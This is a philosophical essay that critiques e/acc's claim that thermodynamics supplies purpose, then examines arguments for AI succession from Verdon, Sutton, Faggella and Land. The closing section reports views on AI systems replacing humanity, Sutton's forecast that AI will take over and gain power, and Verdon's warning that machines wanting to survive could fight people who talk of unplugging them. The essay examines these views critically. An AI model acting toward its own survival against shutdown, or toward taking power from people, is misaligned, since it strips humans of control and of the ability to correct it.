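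England took up the subject at length in *Every Life Is on Fire* (2020), which combines his research with a reading of the story of Moses. According to the publisher, he uses his theory to examine "how, if at all, science helps us find purpose". *Why Physics Can't Tell Us What Life Is*, an essay adapted from the book for Nautilus, gives a reason for the "if at all". Physicists begin with measurable quantities such as mass and temperature, while biologists begin with a distinction between living and non-living things that people drew before they knew any physics. England argues that what it means to thrive also comes from our own judgement of what counts as succeeding at being alive. Scientists can discover what helps a fish to thrive, but only by starting from that judgement.

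In *Torah and the Thermodynamics of Life*, an interview in the Jewish Review of Books, Jeremy England distinguishes between asking how fast a cat thrown off a building is moving when it lands and asking whether it is alive afterwards. The answer to one question affects the answer to the other, but they are still different questions. He also calls the laws of physics "human contrivances", meaning models that people build to describe what is predictable about the world. If he is right, it makes little sense to credit a law with a will.

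His technical work doesn't give the universe an aim either. He wrote in 2012 that a physicist following individual particles can't attribute more agency to the atoms in a bacterium than to those in the sugar it eats. Someone has to decide which arrangements of atoms count as a bacterium before anyone can say that a bacterium has copied itself.

The founders can't cite England as an authority for the claim that physics supplies a purpose. In a Nautilus interview about the book, he said that describing a person as a collection of atoms shouldn't replace describing that person as a moral being. His modesty doesn't prove the founders wrong, since a scientist can misjudge what follows from his own theory.

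### Falling stones and migrating birds

Even if the founders are right that matter everywhere comes to capture more free energy, that tendency could still have no aim.

The biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished teleomatic from teleonomic processes in "Teleological and Teleonomic: A New Analysis" (1974). Teleomatic processes reach a definite end state simply because of physical laws, as when a falling stone reaches the ground or a hot iron bar cools to room temperature. A programme guides teleonomic processes, such as a bird's flight south for the winter and the workings of some machines. By a programme, Mayr meant coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it towards an end. A bird blown off course by a storm may correct its direction, whereas a stone that lands on a ledge stays there.

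Mayr named gravity and the second law of thermodynamics as the laws that most often govern teleomatic processes. On his account, cooling coffee has an end state but no goal, and the same is true of the universe as its entropy rises. He didn't think natural selection had a goal either, because it favours organisms for what has already worked and can't plan ahead. Engineers do plan ahead when they build a power station, but the goal belongs to them and not to the universe.

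Someone could reject Mayr's requirement of a programme and say that a process has an aim if it reaches the same result from many different starting points. Coffee passes this test because it cools to room temperature wherever we put the cup, and so does a marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl. If an aim requires nothing more, the universe may have one, but it is no more worth promoting than the marble's.

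Another problem is that if the aim of the universe is wherever the second law is taking it, then its aim is heat death, but the founders want the long period before that, when civilizations are growing. Aristotle argued in the *Physics* that the last stage of a process isn't always its purpose, and ridiculed a poet who said that a dead man had reached the end for which he was born.

### Could the universe have a function?

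Hearts and eyes have purposes in some sense, although nobody designed them. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is whichever of its effects explains why it is there. Plants have chlorophyll because it captures light, so capturing light is its function. Chlorophyll also makes lawns green, but that isn't why plants have it.

Wright's definition may be too broad. A hurricane lasts because it keeps drawing heat from warm seawater, so the definition seems to give hurricanes a function. In 1984, Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, tied functions more closely to history. In the basic case, a thing has a function if it was copied from earlier things partly because of what they did. Hurricanes aren't copied from earlier hurricanes, so they have no function in this sense.

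Millikan's account also separates functions from tendencies. The function of a sperm cell is to fertilize an egg, yet nearly all sperm cells die without doing so. Anyone who inferred their function from what they tend to do would get it wrong. So even a complete record of where matter tends to go wouldn't show what, if anything, it is for.

The universe would need ancestors to have a function of this kind. The physicist Lee Smolin has suggested that it might have some. In his theory, each black hole gives rise to a new universe with slightly different physical constants, so universes that make many black holes leave many descendants. If he is right, our universe might have the function of producing black holes. The theory is speculative, and even if someone confirmed it, nobody would have a duty to make black holes. Knowing what pain evolved to do doesn't settle what we should want, and neither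 would knowing the function of the universe.

A maker could also give the universe a function, as a potter does with a jug. But believers don't usually infer their God's intentions from entropy, and Verdon's "thermodynamic god" is at least partly a joke.

### The case for gradient reduction

In *Into the Cool* (2005), Eric Schneider and Dorion Sagan summarize the second law as "nature abhors a gradient" and argue that life's natural purpose is to reduce the gradient between the hot Sun and cold space. A gradient is a difference across a distance, such as the difference in temperature between a stove and the air above it.

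Schneider and Sagan's best argument is that organized structures can appear because they reduce gradients. When a thin layer of oil is gently heated from below, heat passes through it from molecule to molecule. With stronger heating, the oil starts to circulate in regular cells, which carry the heat upwards much faster. Nobody programmed the cells, and they vanish when the heat is turned off. Schneider and Sagan think living things are a more elaborate case. Mayr can point to the programme in a bird's genes, but he still has to explain how matter came to have programmes. If programmes arose because they helped matter to reduce gradients, then a bird's purposes developed from gradient reduction, and the difference between stones and birds is less sharp than Mayr thought.

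Schneider and Sagan also cite aerial surveys over Oregon, which found that an old forest was around 25 °C on a summer's day, while a nearby quarry and a patch of cleared land were around 50 °C. They take this as evidence that mature ecosystems break down the energy in sunlight more completely. This answers the example of the tree in the barrier better than the founders have.

However, a forest stays cool largely by evaporating water, and the vapour releases that heat again when it condenses higher in the atmosphere. The temperature difference on the ground therefore overstates the difference in what the planet sends into space. A forest also absorbs more sunlight than pale rock because it is darker, but painting the rock black would have a similar effect.

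Living things also preserve gradients. Fur keeps an animal's heat in. Plants store a little of the Sun's energy in wood and seeds, and some of it stayed underground as coal for 300 million years. Schneider and Sagan can reply that organisms save energy in one place to use it later, and that they dissipate far more than they store. This is true, but it makes reducing gradients look like something organisms do to live and reproduce. We would then explain both fur and leaves by how they helped earlier animals and plants leave descendants.

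Even if life exists because it reduces gradients, it has a purpose only in the sense that circulating oil has one. A person who learned that her ancestors arose because they helped cool the Earth would know something remarkable about her origins, but she would still have to decide what to do with her life.

### Helping the inevitable

People who think history has a direction have long had trouble explaining why anyone should work to bring about its outcome. The German legal philosopher Rudolf Stammler raised this problem with Marxists in the 1890s. He observed that nobody forms a party to bring about an eclipse of the Moon, yet Marxists organized parties to bring about socialism while saying it was inevitable.

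E/acc faces the same dilemma. If physics guarantees growth, growth doesn't need a movement. If it doesn't, the tendency towards growth alone gives people no reason to choose it. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* compares the situation to being thrown out of an aeroplane, when nobody can choose whether to obey gravity. If we do have a choice about growth, the universe's tendency towards it can't be very strong.

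The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov had a good answer to Stammler. An eclipse doesn't depend on what people do, but socialism would come about through their actions, so socialists' efforts could help make it inevitable. Verdon could say the same about engineers. Perhaps civilization is bound to grow because enough people will always want to build things.

This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to join in. The engineers in the forecast build things because they want to be rich or are curious about a problem, and the forecast depends on their having such motives. A woman who doesn't want to build a larger data centre gets no reason to build one from reading that other people will. If the forecast is still correct when she declines, it didn't depend on her, and if it fails because too many people decline, the outcome wasn't inevitable.

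Verdon's best reply builds on his remark that people can avoid harming themselves along the way. They may also affect when the outcome arrives, even if they can't prevent it. Similarly, a midwife can't keep a pregnancy from ending, but her work matters a great deal to the mother and child.

Timing affects the outcome much less than it affects the people living through it. Suppose that an energy-rich civilization is certain to arise and will last until a fixed date a billion years from now. Starting a century earlier makes it last longer by one part in ten million. But most people now alive will live less than a century, and they may gain medicines from faster growth or suffer accidents that a slower pace would have avoided.

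A doctor may give a mother a drug to speed up labour that has gone on too long, or one to delay labour that has started ten weeks early. The baby is coming in both cases, and the doctor chooses the drug by asking which will be better for the mother and child.

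## Can entropy or energy use rank possible futures?

If some thermodynamic quantity were good in itself, people could tell which of two futures is better by calculating which contains more of it. Verdon's writings and interviews suggest four candidates: the final entropy of the universe, the rate of entropy production, the free energy that living things capture, and how long civilization lasts.

Verdon thinks human feelings have biased our judgement about what is good, so a strange ranking of futures wouldn't by itself rule out any of these quantities. A quantity would have a more serious problem if it gave the same score to futures that differ in everything he cares about, or the highest score to one he would reject.

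### The entropy at the end

Suppose two sealed, insulated rooms each contain a cup of hot coffee, a small engine and a music box. In the first room, nobody connects the engine, and the coffee cools. In the second, the engine runs on the coffee's heat and drives the music box until the coffee is as cool as the air. The sound turns into heat too. A week later, both rooms have the same temperature and entropy, and a physicist who measured them couldn't tell which room the music had played in.

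The universe may end in a similar way. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) describes the predicted outcome as heat death, about 10¹⁰⁰ years from now, after black holes have evaporated and the expansion of the universe has scattered the remaining particles. Because this expansion is accelerating, the universe also has a cosmic event horizon, and light from beyond it will never reach us. Physicists assign this horizon an entropy proportional to its area. *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues, 2024) puts that entropy at about 3 × 10¹²² in units of Boltzmann's constant. *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010) gives an upper limit on the entropy of the region we can now observe, which levels off at about 10¹²³. A future full of music and one in which life dies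 out tomorrow would approach the same final state.

This forecast assumes that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, stays constant. If it decays, as Profumo and colleagues point out, there may be no such horizon. But living things would still make almost no difference to the total, because black holes hold nearly all the entropy of the matter and light we can observe. Egan and Lineweaver (2009), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, added up the main contributions:

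| Part of the observable universe | Entropy (units of Boltzmann's constant) |
|---|---|
| Giant black holes at the centres of galaxies | 3.1 × 10¹⁰⁴ |
| Black holes left behind by stars | 5.9 × 10⁹⁷ |
| Background light from the early universe | 5.4 × 10⁸⁹ |
| Gas between stars and between galaxies | 7.1 × 10⁸¹ |
| Stars | 9.5 × 10⁸⁰ |

Profumo and colleagues later estimated a much lower entropy for the giant black holes, 8.6 × 10¹⁰¹. That is still more than a trillion times the entropy of the background light.

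### A shell around the Sun

A defender can rank futures by how fast they use energy or produce entropy instead of by the final total. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* suggests this when it describes converting free energy to entropy "faster" as more optimal.

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that an advanced civilization might surround its star with structures that absorb all its light. Suppose a shell absorbs the Sun's whole output, about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and radiates it as heat at 300 kelvin, a warm room temperature. The shell would have to be about 1.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is.

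Once its temperature is steady, the shell sends out as much energy as it takes in, and its own entropy stops changing. So the entropy it produces is the entropy of the heat it sends out minus the entropy of the sunlight it absorbs. Thermal radiation with energy E at temperature T has an entropy of 4/3 × E/T, which follows from the formula that Egan and Lineweaver use for the background light. The Sun's surface is at about 5,800 kelvin, so in each second:

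entropy out = 4/3 × (3.8 × 10²⁶) / 300 = 1.69 × 10²⁴ joules per kelvin

entropy in = 4/3 × (3.8 × 10²⁶) / 5,800 = 0.09 × 10²⁴ joules per kelvin

entropy produced = 1.60 × 10²⁴ joules per kelvin

Dividing heat by temperature, as with the coffee, would give 1.2 × 10²⁴. The larger figure is correct here because radiation produces extra entropy when it escapes into cold space.

The calculation depends only on the power and the two temperatures. The shell could be a cloud of inert dust. If minds can run on computers, it could also be a computer running billions of happy minds, or one running billions of minds in constant agony. All three shells would produce 1.6 × 10²⁴ joules per kelvin of entropy each second. The thinking makes no difference, because every joule a mind uses also leaves the shell as heat.

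Dust already turns a great deal of starlight into infrared light without anyone's help. This responds to an objection Verdon could make, that dust doesn't gather into shells around stars and only intelligent beings would build one. Profumo and colleagues calculated the entropy of the light that stars and galaxies have given off since the early universe. Nearly all of that entropy is in infrared light, which comes mainly from dust warmed by starlight. The visible light has only about one eighty-fifth as much entropy as the infrared.

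Profumo and colleagues also mention a scientific use of entropy production as a sign of life. The physicist Raphael Bousso and his collaborators compare possible universes with different amounts of dark energy, using entropy production as a stand-in for the number of observers each would contain. That may be reasonable for whole universes, where they only need a rough average, but it doesn't measure whether the observers are glad to exist.

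Black holes strengthen the case against maximizing entropy. A black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass, and the one at the centre of our galaxy is about four million times as massive as the Sun. Feeding the Sun to it would add about 8 × 10⁸³ units of entropy, whereas the shell would add about 4 × 10⁶⁴ over ten billion years, roughly the Sun's whole lifetime. Destroying the solar system would therefore produce about 2 × 10¹⁹ times as much entropy as running a civilization on its sunlight, and would do so sooner.

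Nobody in e/acc recommends sending the Sun into a black hole. A defender could say that only the entropy produced by living things counts, but a civilization could steer the Sun into the black hole on purpose, and the resulting entropy would then count.

### Putting the energy to work

Free energy capture is a better measure than entropy in the case of the dust, because someone who counts only the free energy that does work can rank both computers above the dust. Engines could in principle turn more than nine-tenths of the energy in sunlight into work, whereas the dust turns all of it straight into heat.

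The computers themselves still tie because they run on the same power. An engineer who checked the wiring and the electricity meters would find no difference between the happy minds and the suffering ones. They would also tie with a fourth shell, in which the same engines drive paddles that stir tanks of water for ten billion years. The paddles do work in the physicist's sense, but nobody benefits from it.

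Counting joules also leaves out when people use them. Free energy depends on the temperature of the surroundings, and the universe is cooling, so the same store of energy may provide more useful work later.

### Using the energy now or waiting for the cold

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer that erases one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature of its surroundings. Resetting a memory cell that might hold 0 or 1 removes one of the two possibilities, so the entropy of the cell falls and the entropy of something else has to rise. In most of space today, the coldest surroundings available are the background radiation, at 2.7 kelvin. At that temperature, one joule is enough for at most about 4 × 10²² erasures.

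Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, point out that the minimum energy needed to erase a bit will fall as the universe cools. In about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature of empty space will reach a floor of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and a joule will then be enough for up to 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it is now. They conclude that a civilization that wants to do as much computing as possible should gather its fuel and then aestivate, or lie dormant as some animals do in hot summers. This might explain why we see no aliens.

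They also found that a civilization gets more out of its energy by using it slowly after the wait, because using less power keeps it colder. One of their example civilizations spans a supercluster of galaxies and uses about ten billion watts, the output of a large power station. The table compares it with an invented civilization of the same size that burns the same fuel in ten billion years, starting now. The invented civilization's figures come from putting its power into their formulas, and all the figures in the table are rough.

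| | Fast civilization | Slow civilization |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy used (joules) | 2 × 10⁶² | 2 × 10⁶² |
| Power (watts) | 6 × 10⁴⁴ | 10¹⁰ |
| Time it lasts (years) | 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Working temperature (kelvin) | 4 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Entropy produced per second (joules per kelvin) | 10⁴⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Entropy produced in total (joules per kelvin) | 4 × 10⁶¹ | 2 × 10⁷⁰ |
| Bits erased | 4 × 10⁸⁴ | 2 × 10⁹³ |

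Both civilizations use the same total energy, so total energy use can't rank them. The fast one produces entropy 10²⁶ times as quickly. If protons don't decay first, which is unknown, the slow one lasts longer, does more computing and eventually produces more entropy. The slow one would also have a lower Kardashev rating than humanity, which already uses about 2,000 times as much power. The visiting aliens in Hsu's thought experiment, who judge a civilization by the energy it controls, would probably overlook it.

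Verdon told Manifold that he wants to maximize the coherence time of civilization, so perhaps he would choose the slow one. But persistence by itself is an odd thing to maximize. His term comes from quantum computing, where engineers want quantum states to last so that they can run calculations. They can often make a state last longer by isolating it, but a state that nothing can reach is useless for computing, so they compare how long it lasts with how long each operation takes. A civilization that slept for a trillion years and woke for an afternoon would also persist for a very long time, but we would need to know what its members did that afternoon to judge whether the sleep was worthwhile.

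### The reply to the sleeping aliens

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that aliens have no reason to wait for the universe to cool. Sandberg and colleagues assumed that a civilization has to release its unwanted entropy into the background radiation. Bennett and colleagues reply that it can put the entropy into anything that hasn't yet reached equilibrium, and that the universe is full of such things.

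Suppose a civilization has two identical metal blocks, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 200, and each block needs one joule to warm by one kelvin. If the blocks touch, they settle at 300 kelvin and their total entropy rises by 0.118 joules per kelvin. If the civilization instead connects them with an ideal engine that powers its erasing machine, the blocks also end at 300 kelvin, but the rise in their entropy now comes from erasing about 1.2 × 10²² bits. The result doesn't depend on the temperature of the sky, so it is the same whether the civilization does this today or in a trillion years.

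On this account, the resource a civilization uses up is negentropy, the gap between the entropy of its matter and the maximum possible at the same energy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any date, so waiting becomes worthwhile only after the civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within that matter. At that stage, by Bennett and colleagues' formula, a store of matter at 300 kelvin would allow about ten times as many erasures under a sky at 0.3 kelvin as under one at 3 kelvin. But they doubt that even this advantage would survive in a more realistic model of the universe.

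If Bennett and colleagues are right, the slow civilization in the table wasted its time, and the fast one could have done far more computing than Sandberg and colleagues' formula allows. The two groups draw opposite conclusions about whether to use the matter now, although both accept the second law. Both assume that the civilization wants something, and neither derives what it wants from thermodynamics. Sandberg and colleagues say computation needn't be a final goal, only something useful for nearly any goal, such as happiness or knowledge. Bennett and colleagues apply their argument equally to a civilization that wants to make works of art the size of galaxies.

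Both groups treat entropy as a drawback to accept for the sake of something else. In the example of the blocks, the civilization can add 0.118 joules per kelvin of entropy, and it adds all of it whether it corrects errors in a poem or a torture program, or lets the blocks touch and gets nothing. Someone who values the entropy itself has no reason to prefer any of these outcomes. A good reason not to waste the blocks comes from valuing something else, such as the poem.

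### Cream in the coffee

A defender might say that the founders want "greater and smarter civilizations" and never cared about entropy for its own sake. Entropy rises as these civilizations grow, so it could still be a sign of them.

Aaronson and colleagues used a simulation of cream mixing into coffee to test how entropy and complexity are related. They filled the top half of a grid with cream particles and the bottom half with coffee. At each step, the program picked a random pair of neighbouring cream and coffee particles and swapped them. To estimate the entropy, the researchers saved the whole grid as a file and compressed it, because a file with a simple pattern shrinks much more than a random one.

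Complexity needs a different measure from entropy, because a random mixture has high entropy but little structure to describe. "The Coffee Automaton" simulates cream mixing into coffee on a grid. It estimates complexity by averaging nearby squares, sorting the results into mostly coffee, mostly cream and mixed, and measuring the compressed file size of this blurred picture. The file was small at the start, when the cream sat above the coffee, and small again at the end, when everything was mixed. It was largest in between, when tendrils of cream reached down into the coffee. The estimated entropy rose throughout, while the complexity rose and then fell.

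Aaronson and colleagues think the universe follows the same pattern. It began as a smooth, hot plasma and will end as a thin scatter of particles, and galaxies, planets and people exist in between. If so, complexity rises with entropy for a while, then falls as entropy keeps rising. Someone who used entropy as a sign of thriving civilization would rank the universe highest after every civilization had gone.

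Even while entropy is rising, it isn't a reliable sign of complexity. In a second version of the simulation, the cream particles could pass through one another and share a square. The cream still spread out and the entropy still rose, but Aaronson and colleagues proved that the complexity never becomes large. Both versions obey the second law, so whether complexity becomes large on the way to equilibrium depends on how the particles interact.

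We might instead rank futures by complexity rather than entropy. Aaronson and colleagues measure a system's complexity by how hard a blurred image of it is to compress. They admit that someone has to decide which details are interesting and which to blur, but argue that physics suggests a natural choice, since large features are easier to observe than small ones. That is a reasonable answer for their example of cream mixing into coffee, but it won't help much in ranking futures, because a blurred photograph of a battle may be just as hard to compress as one of a street market.

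### Is entropy the enemy?

Other writers conclude from the same law that people should resist entropy. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took this view in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He thought of entropy as disorder and of information as its opposite. In living things, and in machines that respond to their surroundings, organization increases for a time while the universe as a whole runs down. He called us "shipwrecked passengers on a doomed planet", but thought we should still hold on to human decency.

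The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses "entropy" in a different sense in *The Ethics of Information* (2013). He regards everything that exists as an informational object, and by entropy he means the destruction or corruption of such objects. His first rule is that nobody ought to cause it. He says this isn't the physicist's entropy. Slashing a painting causes a good deal of entropy in Floridi's sense and hardly any in the physicist's, while boiling a kettle does the opposite.

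Neither Wiener nor Floridi flatly contradicts e/acc. When surgeons repair a heart, they restore order in one body and turn a lot of electricity into heat. Wiener would cite the order and e/acc's founders could cite the heat, but they needn't disagree about what happened or whether the surgeons should have operated.

Low entropy isn't reliably good either. Freezing a goldfish solid lowers the entropy of its body but kills the fish. Preferring low entropy also doesn't help rank the shells around the Sun. Freitas, who wanted living things to keep total entropy as low as possible, would have to rank the dust, the happy minds and the suffering minds as equally bad, because futures that tie when higher entropy is better still tie when lower entropy is better.

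In *The Matter of Evil* (2023), the American philosopher Drew Dalton agrees with e/acc that everything in nature, including life, contributes to dissolution. But he thinks this makes material existence a kind of evil, and that ethics begins with resisting it. A reader could accept the founders' physical claims about life and entropy and still follow Dalton instead.

Like Verdon, Dalton needs a bridge premise, in his case that destruction and suffering are bad. More people would grant this than would grant that capturing energy is good in itself, which gives his pessimism some advantage. But his value judgment then depends on suffering rather than entropy, and a great deal of the universe's entropy causes no suffering. For example, the harmless background light from the early universe has more than 500 million times as much entropy as all the stars together.

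### What counts as utility?

Verdon's best reply to all these examples is that only energy used for sustenance and growth counts. This excludes the dust, the paddles and the fall into the black hole. The *Notes* have a similar qualification. They describe matter as converting free energy "to more entropy" in one passage, but civilizations as converting it "to utility at grander and grander scales" in another.

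Verdon and bayeslord use the word "utility" throughout but never define it. They write that matter extracts energy and utility from its environment, that markets are good at finding utility, and that new technologies have more of it than old ones.

Their first point suggests a biological meaning, in which a thing has utility if it helps matter preserve and copy itself. Physics can partly make this precise. One test is to cut off a system's energy supply and see whether it falls apart. A cloud of dust would survive, but a living cell would soon break down, so the cell was using the energy to maintain itself. A hurricane would break down too, but it doesn't copy itself, so we can exclude it. So far, the definition doesn't depend on human preferences.

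But the definition still doesn't distinguish between the two computers. The suffering minds may repair their shell and build new ones around other stars just as well as the happy minds do. Verdon regards pain as a signal that an organism is unlikely to last, so he might expect the suffering minds to fail, but that would depend on how somebody had designed them. If the designers used pain to make the minds work harder, the minds might repair their shell 1% faster and spread to more stars. By the biological meaning of utility, the agony would then have made this the better future. Verdon would presumably reject that conclusion, since he has said he wants to avoid unnecessary suffering.

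Economists use "utility" for how well a person's preferences are satisfied. This definition suits what the *Notes* say about markets, where a baker makes money by selling bread that people want. It also gives the right answer about the shells, because the suffering minds would want their lives to end. But under this definition, which future is better depends on preferences. Energy matters because it helps to satisfy them, and a future in which people got what they wanted with half the energy would be no worse.

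"Utility" could also mean usefulness for any purpose, which is close to how Sandberg and colleagues treat computation. A civilization with plenty of energy and intelligence can pursue almost any goal, so this kind of utility is worth having, as money is. But we don't usually rank lives by how much money people had, because some people spent it on things that ruined them.

The qualification answers the dust counterexample to the energy standard, but "utility" can distinguish happy minds from suffering ones only if it includes what those minds want or feel. Verdon turned to physics because he distrusted wants and feelings as a basis for ethics.

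A defender who wants to count both energy and suffering could rank futures by energy first and use suffering only to break ties. The happy shell would then rank above the suffering one. But if the suffering shell captured a single extra watt out of 3.8 × 10²⁶, it would rank higher. To avoid this, the defender has to let less suffering make up for less energy and decide how many watts a day without agony is worth, which thermodynamics can't determine.

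## What follows for replacing humans with AI

AI succession is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI systems to replace humanity as the main bearers of civilization. A thermodynamic standard of value seems to support this view, since under it a joule counts the same whether a person or a machine uses it. For example, the minds in the shells around the Sun could capture all of its light even if none of them were human.

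### What Verdon does and doesn't endorse

According to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". A substrate is the material a mind runs on, which is neurons for us and might be silicon for a machine. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist. He expects that "the light of consciousness/intelligence" will have to move out of biological bodies before it can spread to the stars, and he and bayeslord recommend working directly on the technology for this. Their argument seems to be:

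1. A future is better the more free energy its civilization captures and the more intelligence it supports.
2. It makes no difference whether that civilization consists of people or machines.
3. Most free energy lies far from the Earth, where machines could live and human bodies mostly can't.
4. So a machine civilization among the stars would be better than a human one that stayed at home.
5. People should therefore help to bring it about.

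Someone who accepts all of this can still want humans to stay, but they must then value something besides energy. The Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so machines could leave us all of our sunlight and lose almost nothing. But the first premise, that more captured energy is always better, gives them no reason to leave us even that much.

The founders also argue that if every species in our evolutionary tree had feared "evolutionary forks from itself", our own intelligence would never have emerged. But a fork needn't replace the species it splits from. Humans and chimpanzees share ancestors, and both still exist. Where one branch did displace another, only the survivors are left to judge the result. A Neanderthal mother who foresaw our arrival would have had good reason to resist it for her children's sake, even if we are glad that she failed.

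Verdon forecast a range of futures in 2026, from altered genes to purely synthetic machines, and told Manifold that he is "at peace with all these paths happening". He hopes for a symbiosis in which neither humans nor AIs are parasites on the other. He wants AI to give people longer and healthier lives, and he thinks the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, still has a lot of unexplored potential. He would upload his own mind if he could.

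Verdon also wants to align human and machine interests in both directions. He asks how human culture could come to support the persistence of machines, whereas people usually discuss how to make machines respect human wishes. He warns that if machines ever want to survive, people who talk of unplugging them and bombing data centres could start the war they fear.

In the *Notes* and the interview, Verdon neither calls for anyone's death nor says that humans ought to die out. Hsu, not Verdon, said that something would have gone "very, very badly wrong" if an ape-like creature were still in charge in the far future. But Verdon doesn't treat human survival as a requirement for any acceptable future. When Hsu raised the objection that nothing could make up for the loss of humans, Verdon answered by explaining why evolution gave people such attachments.

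Being at peace with an outcome is different from wanting it, and Verdon isn't really at peace with every outcome, since the prospect of a world government armed with AI horrifies him.

### Machines with nobody inside

The founders want to spread the light of consciousness, so a galaxy of busy machines that felt nothing would presumably disappoint them. We couldn't detect the problem by measuring energy, since the dust and the thinking computers around the Sun produced the same entropy. The founders therefore need some other assurance that our successors would be conscious, and the only one they offer is their claim that "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones.

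In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. It would behave exactly as the person does and use the same amount of energy, so it couldn't be at a disadvantage. The founders must mean something else, such as a highly intelligent machine that works differently from a brain and feels nothing.

Their reassurance is also hard to reconcile with their conjecture that any sufficiently intelligent system is conscious. If that's true, there will be no highly intelligent zombies to outcompete. If such zombies are possible, intelligence doesn't guarantee consciousness, and we need to know what consciousness adds.

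The best argument for the founders is that brains use a lot of energy, so evolution probably wouldn't have kept consciousness if it did nothing useful. But consciousness may be a side effect of something useful, as the redness of blood is a side effect of the iron compound that carries oxygen. It might also be useful only to brains, just as flapping wings help birds fly but airliners do better without them.

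People can evidently do some complicated things without awareness. In 2008 the neuroscientist Beatrice de Gelder and her colleagues described a man, TN, who was blind because strokes had destroyed the visual cortex on both sides of his brain. He walked down a corridor without his stick and avoided every box in it, although he wasn't aware of seeing anything. But patients with this condition, called blindsight, rarely use visual information they aren't aware of unless someone prompts them, which suggests that awareness may help people to act on what they perceive.

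Experiments on learning also partly support the founders. Researchers play a tone and then blow a puff of air at a volunteer's eye, until the volunteer blinks at the tone alone. When the tone continues until the puff, people learn this whether or not they notice the connection. In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire reported that when a silent gap of about a second separated the two, only the people who had noticed the connection learned to blink. Consciousness may therefore help a brain connect events across time. A computer can do this by storing the time of the tone in its memory, presumably without being conscious.

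Larissa Albantakis and colleagues (2014) ran a more direct test by evolving tiny artificial brains in simulation to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. They measured each brain's integrated information, which is roughly how far its parts affect one another as a whole. One theory equates this with consciousness. In harder versions of the game, the successful brains tended to have more of it, because connections that feed back on themselves let a small brain do more. If the theory is right, selection for systems that do more with fewer parts could favour conscious ones. But the same theory implies that an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, whatever software it runs. Today's AI systems, which companies are buying in enormous numbers, would then be the zombies the founders tell us not to worry about.

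Engineers could run a similar test on AI by building two versions of a system, one with a feature that some theory links to consciousness and one without, and comparing how well they perform on the same amount of electricity. This would show whether the feature is useful, but not whether it makes a machine conscious, which depends on whether the theory is right. Verdon told Manifold that machine consciousness is only now becoming a serious debate, which is a good reason not to treat the question as settled.

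Unconscious machines' disadvantage might also take effect too late. Suppose they start with a thousand times as many resources as conscious machines and grow at 1.8% a year, while the conscious ones are more efficient and grow at 2%. The conscious machines would need about 3,500 years to catch up, and the unconscious ones could use their lead to take everything in the meantime. The conscious machines might be miserable too, since a mind can be both efficient and unhappy.

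### Sutton, Faggella and Land

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, makes a case for AI succession that doesn't rely on thermodynamics. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he argued that people should prepare for it instead of resisting it. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that AI or technologically enhanced humans will inevitably take over, because no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power in the long run.

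Each of these steps is a forecast, and the last is the least certain, because people can keep power through laws and property as well as through intelligence. A retired couple, for example, can own shares in a company whose engineers are much cleverer than they are. This arrangement may not survive if machines also run the courts and the police, so Sutton could still be right over a long enough period.

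Sutton compares the creation of designed minds with the first appearance of stars, planets and life, and thinks humanity should be proud of it. But he accepts that we can choose whether to see AI systems as our offspring or as strangers. So although he bases his forecast on a tendency in the world, his case for welcoming the outcome relies on an attitude that he admits is optional.

Sutton favours "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. He doesn't describe succession as a massacre, and his slides, *Creating Human-level AI*, list "sharing power" as the hard problem. Such cooperation is attractive as long as each side has something the other wants, which "Gradual Disempowerment" doubts will last. Sutton's slides also define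 intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." An unconscious machine could satisfy that definition, so his forecast could come true in a world that nobody experiences.

Daniel Faggella, an American who runs an AI research firm, starts from a view about value. He uses the phrase "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He thinks it should have rich conscious experience and keep expanding what living things can do. Faggella expects humanity to give way eventually to something else, as other species have, but he doesn't infer that whatever replaces us will be worthy. He fears that companies racing one another will build something unworthy, and he wants governments to coordinate to prevent this.

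Faggella's standard can therefore count against a particular machine, however much energy it captures. It would exclude the dust around the Sun and any unconscious computer. But Faggella still needs a reason to think a more valuable being should rule. You may refuse to give up your house to a gifted family even if they could make better use of it than you do.

Nick Land makes a darker case for succession. In the 1990s, at the University of Warwick, he began to argue that capitalism was producing an artificial intelligence that would leave humans behind. Lê (2026) argues in *The no-human future* that Land's underlying motive throughout his career has been to criticize human narcissism, the habit of treating reality as though it revolved around us. As a young man Land hoped for a revolution against capitalism, but by 1993 he thought capitalism's technology would do more to humble humanity than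 any revolutionary could. He finds the prospect exhilarating. Science and Culture, a website hostile to Land's ideas, quotes Lê's conclusion that Land is committed to an "inhuman" knowledge of reality rather than to improving human life, and that all we can contribute is "to simply get out of the way".

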